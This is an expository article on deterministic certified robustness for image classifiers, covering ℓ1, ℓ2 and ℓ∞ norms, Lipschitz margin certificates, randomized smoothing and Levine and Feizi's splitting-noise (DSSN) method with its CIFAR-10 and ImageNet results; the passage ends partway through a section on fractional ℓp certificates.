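# Deterministic certified defences against adversarial examples in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms

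## Norm balls, margins and what a certificate guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), two groups discovered the effect independently. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group treated it as a security problem and searched for inputs that would evade support vector machines and neural networks. Christian Szegedy's group found it soon afterwards in deep image classifiers. Many defences followed, but most worked only until someone built a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the most anyone can say about such a defence is that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example.

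A certified defence proves robustness instead of inferring it from failed attacks. With each prediction it returns a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter that prediction. Some certified defences use random sampling, and their radii hold with high probability. Others are deterministic, and their radii hold with certainty, at least in exact arithmetic, without the rounding errors of real computers. Deterministic methods differ considerably depending on how they measure distance, so this section starts with the distance measures.

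### Three ways to measure a change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually in steps of 1/255. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and so have 3,072 such numbers. A change to the image is another list of the same length, δ, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general definition, of which three cases matter here:

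- ℓ1: add up the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- ℓ2: take the ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ∞: take the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The norm ball of radius r around an image is the set of all images within distance r of it.

An ℓ1 budget of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value from 0 to 1, which turns a black dot in a greyscale image white. The same budget can change ten values by about 25 brightness levels each (out of 255), or a thousand values by a quarter of a level each, which is less than the smallest step an image file can store. The ℓ1 norm so allows large changes to a few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to eight levels at once. The ℓ2 norm lies between the two. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or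 a thousand by 8.

Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels out of 255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. Some certificates do carry over between norms. Since ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ for every change δ, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers the ℓ1 ball of radius r. Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ divides the radius by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of little more than one brightness level. This loss is a good reason to design for one norm at a time.

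### Robust, certifiable, correct

A classifier is robust at an input x, to radius ε, if every input within ε of x receives the same class as x. It is certifiable if some computation on the model can establish such a radius. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. Heavy training on distorted images may produce a model that is hard to fool but offers no way of proving it. A two-class linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x + b is easy to certify, because the ℓ2 distance from x to its decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, but that distance may be tiny.

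A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a large certified radius means only that it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius. Certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which is not available to any current method.

Researchers account for correctness when they score a method on labelled test data. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those 800 have a certified radius of at least 0.25, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 60%. Misclassified images do not raise certified accuracy, however large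 their certified radii.

The other 200 correct images are not certified at radius 0.25. Some may have an adversarial example within that distance, while others may be robust but lack a proof, because a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different class. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. An attack gives an upper bound on that share, since any image for which it finds an adversarial example within the radius is not robust.

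### From a margin to a radius

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest. The margin, M, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The margin alone does not measure how far an input can move before the decision changes, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger and leaves every decision unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network (a ResNet-56) near one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07.

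What is missing is a limit on how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance that its input moves:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Given such a limit, a radius follows in a couple of lines. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, work through the case in which each score, taken separately, has constant L. Move the input by a distance r. The top score can fall by at most Lr. A rival can rise by at most Lr. In the worst case both happen at once, so the gap shrinks by up to 2Lr, and the top class stays on top as long as

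r < M / (2L).

If the top two scores are 0.7 and 0.1 and L = 0.5, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.6 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.6. At that distance, the top score could have fallen by 0.3 and the other risen by 0.3, leaving them tied at 0.4.

The factor of 2 allows both scores to move at full speed at the same time. Sometimes more is known. Suppose that the whole list of scores, treated as one vector, has constant L in the ℓ2 norm. If the top score falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² cannot exceed (Lr)², and the two scores have to share one budget. The sum a + b is greatest when they split it equally, and then it equals √2 · Lr. The condition becomes

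r < M / (√2 · L).

With the same scores and the same L = 0.5, the stronger assumption gives a radius of 0.6 / 0.707, or about 0.85, which is 41% larger. The second network in the ResNet-56 comparison has a certificate of this type. It is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never enlarges an ℓ2 distance, and its certified radius at the image is about 0.24. By the formula, that radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34. This is a thirtieth of the ordinary network's margin, but the distance is more than three times as large.

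In general, if a score vector has Lipschitz constant L from ℓp to ℓp, the divisor is L · 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) has the same factor in another notation. The divisor is √2 · L for ℓ2 and 2L for ℓ∞, where bounding the vector amounts to bounding each score separately. For ℓ1 it would be L, but only when L bounds the combined change in the scores. Levine and Feizi measure their inputs in ℓ1 but divide by 2L, because their method bounds each score separately and so doesn't limit the combined change to L.

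A further refinement is to bound the difference between the top score and each rival directly, with a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The certified radius is then the smallest ratio of score gap to constant, and the runner-up need not be the class that sets it. For example, a runner-up that trails by 0.5 with a constant of 0.5 cannot catch up before a distance of 1.0, but a class that trails by 0.8 with a constant of 1.6 could catch up at 0.5.

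### Why the layer constants of an ordinary network do not help

All of this presupposes a known L. For a network there is an obvious way to get one. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then applying g after f gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖,

so the constants of composed layers multiply. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, also known as its spectral norm, which is the most by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. ReLU, the common activation that sets negative numbers to zero, has constant 1. Multiplying the spectral norms therefore gives a valid constant for a plain feed-forward network. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its input, gets 1 plus the constant of the layer, as Luo and colleagues show.

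The result is valid but almost useless for a network trained without certification in mind. If each of twenty layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 2, the product is about a million. The true constant is usually far smaller, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding it is NP-hard even for two layers. They also measured the gap on networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true value. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6, so the product was about five times too large. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1, a ratio of more than a thousand.

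The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend not to align, which makes the product larger than the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if the directions were random, and each layer had one dominant direction, every activation layer would lower the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. Real layers don't meet these assumptions, but a loss at every layer still compounds with depth.

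On image networks, the product can be far larger than any slope found by searching. For a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 4.5 million, while the steepest slope they could find was 108. That search gives only a lower bound, which they thought was probably too low. With a product of 4.5 million, even a generous margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0000016, some 2,500 times smaller than one brightness level. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and found that the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at any of 200,000 images.

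A sharper Lipschitz estimate only partly helps an ordinary network. Scaman and Virmaux's improved method cut the 4.5 million bound by a factor of five. Bounds that hold only near one input are much tighter when the neighbourhood is small. For a 30-layer network whose product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) brought the bound close to the actual slope at the chosen point, 0.0015. That network had random weights, though, and a trained one may actually be steep. The ResNet-56 above lost its whole margin within 0.07, so no estimate could certify that image beyond that distance. A more promising approach is to build a network from layers with small, known constants and train it for large margins under that limit.

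### Certifying networks as they are

Some methods work on ordinary networks without modifying them. Complete verification encodes the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints, and a solver then either proves that the prediction holds throughout the ball or finds a counterexample. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. Bound propagation, which passes intervals or linear bounds through the layers, is faster but may fail to certify an input that is robust. The bounds may include values that no permitted input could produce, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that they must include every value that a permitted input could produce.

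Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It takes any classifier, the base classifier, and builds a new one by vote. In the Gaussian version of Cohen and colleagues, one adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier would return most often over all possible noise. If that class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

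R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With only p₁ in hand, one can assume the worst, p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The proof uses the least robust base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. For a shift δ, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) away from x for the top class to have probability p₁. A shorter shift keeps the centre of the noise on the top class's side of the boundary, so that class keeps more than half of the vote. Any other base classifier with the same p₁ gives the top class at least as large a share of the vote after the same shift.

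The formula for R can also be derived from the margin certificate. Brau and colleagues note that smoothing makes each class's Φ⁻¹(p) a function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Smoothing therefore provides a known Lipschitz constant even when the original network's constant is unknown. Using the Φ⁻¹(p) values as the scores and dividing their gap by 2L, with L = 1/σ, gives exactly R.

The radius would be guaranteed if p₁ were known, but nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to count how many the network assigns to that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on p₁ that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, with α = 0.001 in most of their experiments. If the bound is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.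 If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

The guarantee is probabilistic because of that bound. In up to one run in a thousand, an unlucky sample can put the bound above the true p₁. The radius may then be too large, and the output doesn't show the error. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the share of test images that they certify an "approximate" certified accuracy. Taking more samples, which increases computing time, or choosing a smaller α, which reduces the radius, can make such errors rarer but cannot rule them out. Ruling them out requires a different kind of noise, with so few possible values that a computer can go through them all and calculate the average exactly.

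## Splitting noise: an exact ℓ1 certificate for any classifier

Levine and Feizi found noise of this kind for the ℓ1 norm. Their method, Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN), accepts any base classifier and computes the smoothed scores exactly, using 132 to 3,091 evaluations per image in their experiments. They developed it from an earlier method that adds uniform noise to every pixel.

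### Uniform noise

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived a certificate for uniform noise instead. This noise adds an independent random amount between −λ and λ to each number in the input, with every amount equally likely.

Let f(z) be the base classifier's output for one class on an input z. It lies between 0 and 1, and if the classifier simply votes, it is 1 for the class that the classifier picks and 0 for the rest. The smoothed score p(x) is the average of f over all noisy copies of x. In the ℓ1 norm, it has Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ):

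|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₁ / (2λ).

The proof is geometric. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides 2λ centred on x, and the noisy copies of x′ fill an equal cube centred on x′. Inside the overlap, both averages include the same points with the same weight, so only points outside it can make the averages differ. If x′ = x + δ, the overlap is a box with sides 2λ − |δᵢ|. The fraction of each cube outside the overlap is 1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2λ), which is at most ∑|δᵢ|/2λ. Since f stays between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most this sum.

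Lee and colleagues obtained an ℓ1 radius of λ(2p₁ − 1), where p₁ is the top class's share of the vote. They offered it as a warm-up example and called the radius inadequate because it can never exceed λ.

The example worked better than they expected. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used the same noise to get the best ℓ1 results of the time. On CIFAR-10 they certified 59% of test images at radius 1 and 18% at radius 4, compared with 39% and 3% for Laplace noise, the previous best. Their explanation was that, of all shapes with a given volume, a cube keeps the largest overlap with a copy of itself after a small shift of fixed ℓ1 size in the worst direction.

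These certificates are still probabilistic because Yang and colleagues, like Cohen and colleagues, estimated each vote from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Computing the average exactly would require going through every combination of noise values across all the pixels. The proof doesn't allow fewer combinations, because it requires the noisy copies to fill the whole cube evenly, which they do only if the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in all the others.

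### Cutting instead of adding

Levine and Feizi draw a cut position sᵢ for each coordinate i, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, instead of adding noise. Suppose first that λ is at least 0.5. A cut below 1 divides the range of pixel values into two intervals, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the interval that contains xᵢ. A cut at 0.4, for example, turns pixel values up to 0.4 into 0.2 and higher values into 0.7. A cut above 1 leaves the range undivided, so the base classifier receives 0.5 whatever the pixel's value.

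When λ is below 0.5, one cut leaves intervals that are too long, so the method cuts again at sᵢ + 2λ, sᵢ + 4λ and so on. Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* that the midpoint always carries as much information as the interval, because with λ fixed it determines both ends.

The smoothed score p(x) is again the average of the base classifier's output, now over all cuts. It has the same Lipschitz constant as before, 1/(2λ), but the proof is different. Take two inputs, x and x′ = x + δ, and apply the same cuts to both. A coordinate looks the same in both unless a cut falls between xᵢ and x′ᵢ. For a change no larger than 2λ, that happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). (If the total change exceeds 2λ, the bound is above 1 and holds trivially.) The probability that at least one coordinate looks different is at most the sum of the separate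 probabilities:

|δ₁|/(2λ) + … + |δ_d|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

In all other cases the base classifier receives identical inputs and returns identical outputs. When the inputs differ, the outputs differ by at most 1. The two averages therefore differ by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

Adding up the probabilities relies on the union bound, which holds however the events depend on one another. Suppose that each of two pixels has a 10% chance of looking different. The chance that at least one looks different is 19% if the cuts are independent, 10% if the pixels always change together, and 20% if they never change together. The union bound gives 20%, which covers every case. The cuts in different pixels may therefore depend on each other in any way, as long as each cut is uniform on its own.

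### From a random average to an exact one

This freedom alone does not reduce the average to a finite sum, because a cut could fall at any real number. But pixel values in image files are multiples of 1/q, with q = 255 for ordinary images, and the exact position of a cut between two neighbouring values makes no difference. Levine and Feizi therefore place cuts only at the half-steps 1/(2q), 3/(2q), 5/(2q) and so on up to 2λ, choosing λ so that 2λ is a multiple of 1/q. This gives 2λq possible positions. Two pixel values that differ by |δᵢ| have exactly q|δᵢ| of those positions between them, so the probability of a cut between them is still |δᵢ|/(2λ).

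If every pixel had its own independent cut, an exact average would need (2λq)^d evaluations of the base classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.5, that is 255 to the power of 3,072, a number with 7,393 digits. But the cuts don't have to be independent. Levine and Feizi give each coordinate a fixed offset vᵢ, which they choose once, before training. They then use a single base value for the whole image:

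sᵢ = (s_base + vᵢ) mod 2λ.

As the base value takes each of its 2λq positions, every pixel's cut moves through the same positions, starting from a different place and wrapping round at the end. Each cut therefore visits each position exactly once, which is all the proof requires. Computing the exact average takes 2λq evaluations, or 255 in the example.

Giving every pixel the same offset would be simpler and would keep the certificate valid, but the classifier would be close to useless at large λ. At the highest noise level in Levine and Feizi's experiments, λ is about 6.06 and there are 3,091 cut positions, of which only 255 lie below 1. In the other 92% of evaluations, every pixel would become 0.5, and the base classifier would receive a plain grey image. If it votes for a single class, the same class would receive that 92% of the vote on every photograph. A base classifier with fractional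 scores could split the grey image's score evenly among the classes, but then at most 1/(2λ) of the total would depend on the photograph, and no certified radius could exceed 0.5 for any λ.

With scattered offsets, each pixel is still blank in 92% of the evaluations, but different pixels are blank in different evaluations. In any one evaluation, around 250 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image carry information, namely which side of a known cut they lie on. Levine and Feizi generate the offsets pseudorandomly and store the seed with the classifier, since the guarantee holds only if every prediction uses the same offsets. The choice of seed hardly matters, as the best certified accuracies from three seeds stayed within 0.65 percentage points of each other at every radius.

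### Two pixels and five cuts

The whole method can be worked by hand for an image with two pixels and q = 4, where each pixel value is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Let 2λ = 5/4, which gives 2λq = 5 cut positions: 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 9/8. Let the first pixel's offset be 0 and the second pixel's be 1/2. The table compares the inputs x = (1/4, 3/4) and x′ = (1/2, 1/2), which are an ℓ1 distance of 1/2 apart.

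| Cut in pixel 1 | Cut in pixel 2 | Base classifier's input for x | Base classifier's input for x′ | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 5/8 | (9/16, 13/16) | (9/16, 5/16) | no |
| 3/8 | 7/8 | (3/16, 7/16) | (11/16, 7/16) | no |
| 5/8 | 9/8 | (5/16, 1/2) | (5/16, 1/2) | yes |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | (7/16, 9/16) | (7/16, 9/16) | yes |
| 9/8 | 3/8 | (1/2, 11/16) | (1/2, 11/16) | yes |

In the first row, the cut in the second pixel falls between 1/2 and 3/4. In the second row, the cut in the first pixel falls between 1/4 and 1/2. The other three rows are the same for x and x′, so the two smoothed scores can differ by at most 2/5 for any base classifier. The formula gives the same bound, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) = (1/2)/(5/4) = 2/5.

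If the second pixel's offset had been 1/4, both separating cuts would have fallen in the same evaluation, and only one row in five would have differed. The bound of 2/5 would still have been correct, but it would not have been tight for this pair.

### The certified radius

Each class now has a smoothed score with Lipschitz constant L = 1/(2λ), so the margin certificate M/(2L) becomes

r = λ(p₁ − p₂).

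In the two-pixel example, λ is 5/8. If all five evaluations vote for the same class, the margin is 1 and the radius is 5/8. Distances between inputs come in steps of 1/4, so this covers every input up to 1/2 away. At that distance at most two votes can change, so the class still wins by at least three to two. At a distance of 3/4, three votes can change, which is enough for the class to lose.

A unanimous vote gives r = λ, the largest radius that can be certified. Lee and colleagues faced the same limit, and only more noise can raise it. Certifying a radius of 4 requires a λ of at least 4. With λ = 6.06, it requires a margin of 0.66, for example 83% of the vote against 17%.

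Computing the average exactly also allows a certificate when the top class lacks a majority. Like Cohen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues estimated only p₁ and took p₂ to be 1 − p₁. If the top class has 45% of the vote and the runner-up 25%, this assumption sets p₂ to 55% and rules out any certificate. DSSN computes all the scores, so it can use the actual 25% and certify a radius of 0.2λ.

The Lipschitz constant cannot be improved, because for every permitted way of linking the cuts, Levine and Feizi construct a base classifier whose smoothed score changes by exactly ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) between two inputs. The radius can still be smaller than necessary. When all pixels share one cut and λ is above 1, a two-class classifier's vote may be so lopsided that no input could reverse it, yet the formula gives a finite radius.

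### Additive noise cannot take the same shortcut

Linked cuts work, but linking uniform noise in the same way, by adding one random number to all pixels, does not. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels and λ = 0.5. The base classifier outputs 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The two inputs, x = (0.8, 0.2) and x′ = (0.6, 0.4), are an ℓ1 distance of 0.4 apart.

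Adding the same amount to both pixels does not change the difference between them. The difference is 0.6 in every noisy copy of x, so the smoothed score is exactly 1. It is 0.2 in every noisy copy of x′, so the score there is 0. A Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ) = 1 would allow the score to change by at most 0.4, but it changes by 1. The noise in each pixel, taken alone, has the distribution that the theorem for uniform noise requires, but the noisy copies of x and x′ lie on two distinct parallel lines.

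With a single shared cut, however, the same two inputs look different only if the cut falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, no base classifier can distinguish them. Additive noise shifts a pixel's exact value without discarding it, so linked noise in another pixel can reveal the shift. A cut keeps only the interval a pixel is in, and no other pixel can restore the lost information.

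### An easier input at high noise

Splitting noise has another advantage, unrelated to exactness. Under uniform noise with λ = 6.06, a pixel's noisy value can be anything from −6.06 to 7.06. 92% of the time it lands between −5.06 and 6.06, where any original value from 0 to 1 could have produced it with equal probability, so it gives no information about the original. The base classifier has to learn that −3, 0.2 and 5 are equivalent, and that only values near the two ends carry information.

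Under splitting noise the pixel is uninformative just as often, but its value is then always 0.5. Levine and Feizi show that a simple formula, applied to each pixel, converts a value with uniform noise into one with splitting noise by mapping every uninformative value to 0.5. In principle, a network could learn this formula. To test whether it does, they placed a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained it in three ways. At high noise levels, uniform noise still gave worse results than splitting noise, perhaps because the denoiser has as much trouble as the classifier with the wide range of uninformative values.

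### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi built on Yang and colleagues' code and matched their training conditions, using a WideResNet-40 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both trained on noisy images. They measured noise by the standard deviation of the uniform noise, σ = λ/√3, and tried 15 values of σ on CIFAR-10, from 0.15 to 3.5. They also retrained the uniform-noise classifiers and came within 1.5 percentage points of the published figures.

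The table shows both methods with and without stability training, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy versions of an image. Each entry is the certified accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the noise level that did best for that radius.

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise | Uniform noise, stability training | DSSN | DSSN, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
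| 0.5 | 70.54% | 71.09% | 72.25% | 71.23% |
| 1.0 | 58.43% | 60.36% | 63.07% | 61.04% |
| 2.0 | 43.16% | 47.08% | 51.33% | 49.39% |
| 3.0 | 25.98% | 38.55% | 42.66% | 42.67% |
| 4.0 | 17.12% | 27.12% | 33.64% | 36.46% |

DSSN's lead over uniform noise grows with the radius. With the better of the two training methods for each, the lead is about one percentage point at radius 0.5 and more than nine at radius 4, where DSSN reaches 36.46% and uniform noise 27.12%.

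Clean accuracy complicates that last comparison a little. The DSSN classifier that certifies 36.46% has a clean accuracy of 54.96%, while the uniform-noise classifier that certifies 27.12% has 57.49%, so DSSN gives up some clean accuracy for its larger lead. Without stability training, DSSN certifies 33.64% at radius 4 with a clean accuracy of 65.40%, beating the best uniform-noise classifier on both measures. It still misclassifies about a third of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which is a large loss of accuracy for a certificate. The loss is smaller at small radii. The classifier that certifies 72.25% at radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 81.50%.

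Stability training raises certified accuracy with uniform noise at every radius in the table, including by ten points at radius 4. With DSSN, it lowers certified accuracy at small radii and clearly raises it only at large ones. Levine and Feizi do not settle why.

They also left out additional training data. Yang and colleagues had used extra unlabelled images or pre-training on ImageNet to certify 74% at radius 0.5, slightly more than DSSN. At radius 1 both methods certified 63%, and at radius 4 uniform noise with pre-training certified 33%, still less than DSSN without extra data.

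On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested certification on 500 images at three noise levels, σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. DSSN had the higher certified accuracy in every setting, although stability training lowered its clean accuracy at high noise. Because the methods were compared at equal noise, these results don't establish the best possible accuracy at each radius. Yang and colleagues had searched a wider range of noise levels for that, and with stability training, uniform noise had certified 55% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and 39% at radius 4. It may matter more that a deterministic method worked on ImageNet at all. In 2022 Levine and Feizi still described DSSN as the only one to have done so for a norm ball.

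### How much of the gain comes from exactness?

DSSN differs from uniform smoothing in that it averages exactly and gives the base classifier a different kind of input. To separate these two differences, Levine and Feizi tested an intermediate method on CIFAR-10 that uses splitting noise with independent cuts and estimates the vote from samples, as Yang and colleagues did.

At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, all three methods performed about equally, though with stability training uniform noise was slightly ahead of DSSN. At medium noise, DSSN beat both other methods, but the intermediate method did no better than uniform noise. Since the kind of noise made little difference there, Levine and Feizi attribute DSSN's gain to the absence of estimation error. At high noise, the largest gap was between uniform noise and the intermediate method, which suggests that the more readable input was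 the main reason for the improvement.

The "estimation error" includes only a small sampling error. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound on p₁ is at most about half a percentage point below the observed share, which reduces the radius by roughly 0.01λ. Assuming that the runner-up has all the remaining votes can reduce the radius far more when those votes are spread over several classes, so this assumption probably causes most of the loss.

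Some of the improvement in this comparison may also come from training rather than from the exact average. Levine and Feizi trained a separate network for each method. The DSSN network was trained on only the 2λq patterns of cuts that its fixed offsets produce, while independent cuts almost never repeat a pattern. A small, fixed set of patterns could well be easier to learn, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the exact average.

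DSSN is faster because it needs fewer evaluations. At σ = 3.5, it took an average of 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, while the method of Yang and colleagues took 13.44 seconds. This 33-fold difference nearly matches the ratio of their evaluation counts, 100,000 to 3,091.

### What the certificate requires

The DSSN theorem applies to any base classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Other exact smoothing methods rely on a restricted kind of model. For example, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) computes the vote exactly for combinations of classifiers that each compare one feature with a threshold.

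A useful radius, however, needs a base classifier that can recognize images after the cuts, and an ordinary network is not trained on such images. Other smoothing methods share this problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy under Gaussian smoothing falls sharply when the base classifier has trained on clean images alone. In practice, using DSSN therefore means training a new network for each noise level.

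Every input value must lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1. Images meet this condition, and *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) later used it to enlarge ℓ1 certificates. The input must also be quantized, and the guarantee covers only altered images whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255. Levine and Feizi consider this a mild restriction, because an attacker who saves an adversarial image as an ordinary file has to round it to those values anyway. For continuous measurements, the cuts still give a valid certificate, but it has to be estimated by sampling.

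Finally, the number of evaluations DSSN needs grows in proportion to λ, and therefore to the largest radius it can certify, whereas sampling uses the same number at every noise level. This hardly matters for ordinary images, since λ would have to reach about 196 before DSSN needed 100,000 evaluations. But the number also grows with q. An image format with 16 bits per value has 65,535 steps instead of 255, so at λ = 6.06 the exact average would take about 795,000 evaluations, eight times as many as Yang and colleagues used.

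## Splitting noise beyond ℓ1, and later ℓ1 certificates

DSSN's certificate is in the ℓ1 norm because the probability that a cut falls between two pixel values is proportional to their difference. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (2022), Levine and Feizi changed that relation by drawing the interval width at random, which gave exact certificates for a family of other distances.

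### Random interval widths

Let w be the spacing between neighbouring cuts in one coordinate, which in DSSN is always 2λ. Two values that differ by z fall into different intervals with probability z/w, or with certainty once z reaches w. Suppose w is 0.2 half the time and 1 the other half. Values 0.2 apart then fall into different intervals 60% of the time, and values 1 apart always do, so the first 0.2 of difference adds 60 percentage points to the probability and the remaining 0.8 adds only 40. Every mixture of widths gives a probability that is concave in z, meaning its curve never gets steeper as z grows.

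The theorem covers any distance that is a sum of concave terms, one for each coordinate:

D(x, x′) = g₁(|x₁ − x′₁|) + … + g_d(|x_d − x′_d|).

Each gᵢ must start at 0, increase, and never exceed 1. If the probability of separating two values that differ by z is at most gᵢ(z) in every coordinate i, then each class's smoothed score changes by at most D(x, x′) between x and x′. The proof uses the same union bound, with gᵢ(z) in place of z/(2λ).

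The base classifier receives the most information when the probability equals g(z) exactly. For a smooth g, Levine and Feizi give a distribution of widths that achieves this:

- widths between 0 and 1 have density −w · g″(w);
- the width is exactly 1 with probability g′(1);
- with the remaining probability, 1 − g(1), there is no cut and the coordinate is blank.

To check this, we can take two values that differ by z. Widths up to z always separate them, which contributes g(z) − z·g′(z) after integration by parts. A larger width w separates them with probability z/w, and these larger widths together contribute z·g′(z). The two contributions sum to g(z).

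### Exponents below 1

The main application is to ℓp distances with p between 0 and 1, where the size of a change is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). For a given ℓ1 size, a change is larger under these distances when it is spread evenly over more values. With p = 1/2, changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 has size 1, but changing four values by 1/4 each has size 4, although both changes have an ℓ1 size of 1. Levine and Feizi knew of no attacks of this kind in practice and presented the defence as a precaution.

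The general method simplifies when g(z) = z^p/(2λ) and 2λ is at least 1. It draws w from the Beta(p, 1) distribution with probability (1 − p)/(2λ), sets w to 1 with probability p/(2λ), and otherwise leaves the coordinate blank. Raising a uniform random number to the power 1/p gives the Beta(p, 1) sample. At p = 1 the method is DSSN. If the top class leads by a margin M, the certified radius is (λM)^(1/p).

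The fractional guarantees are weaker than DSSN's, even though their radii are numerically larger. At λ = 9, the highest noise level in the main experiments, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 81 for p = 1/2 and 729 for p = 1/3, compared with DSSN's ℓ1 radius of 9. All three radii allow nine pixel values to change completely, but the fractional ones cover fewer of the changes that spread over many pixels.

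### Making the average exact again

Averaging exactly is harder than in DSSN because random widths have unequal probabilities. In DSSN, every cut position is equally likely and one rotation can line up all the pixels. If Levine and Feizi had used one width for the whole image at a time, every pixel would have gone blank together, as in DSSN without scattered offsets.

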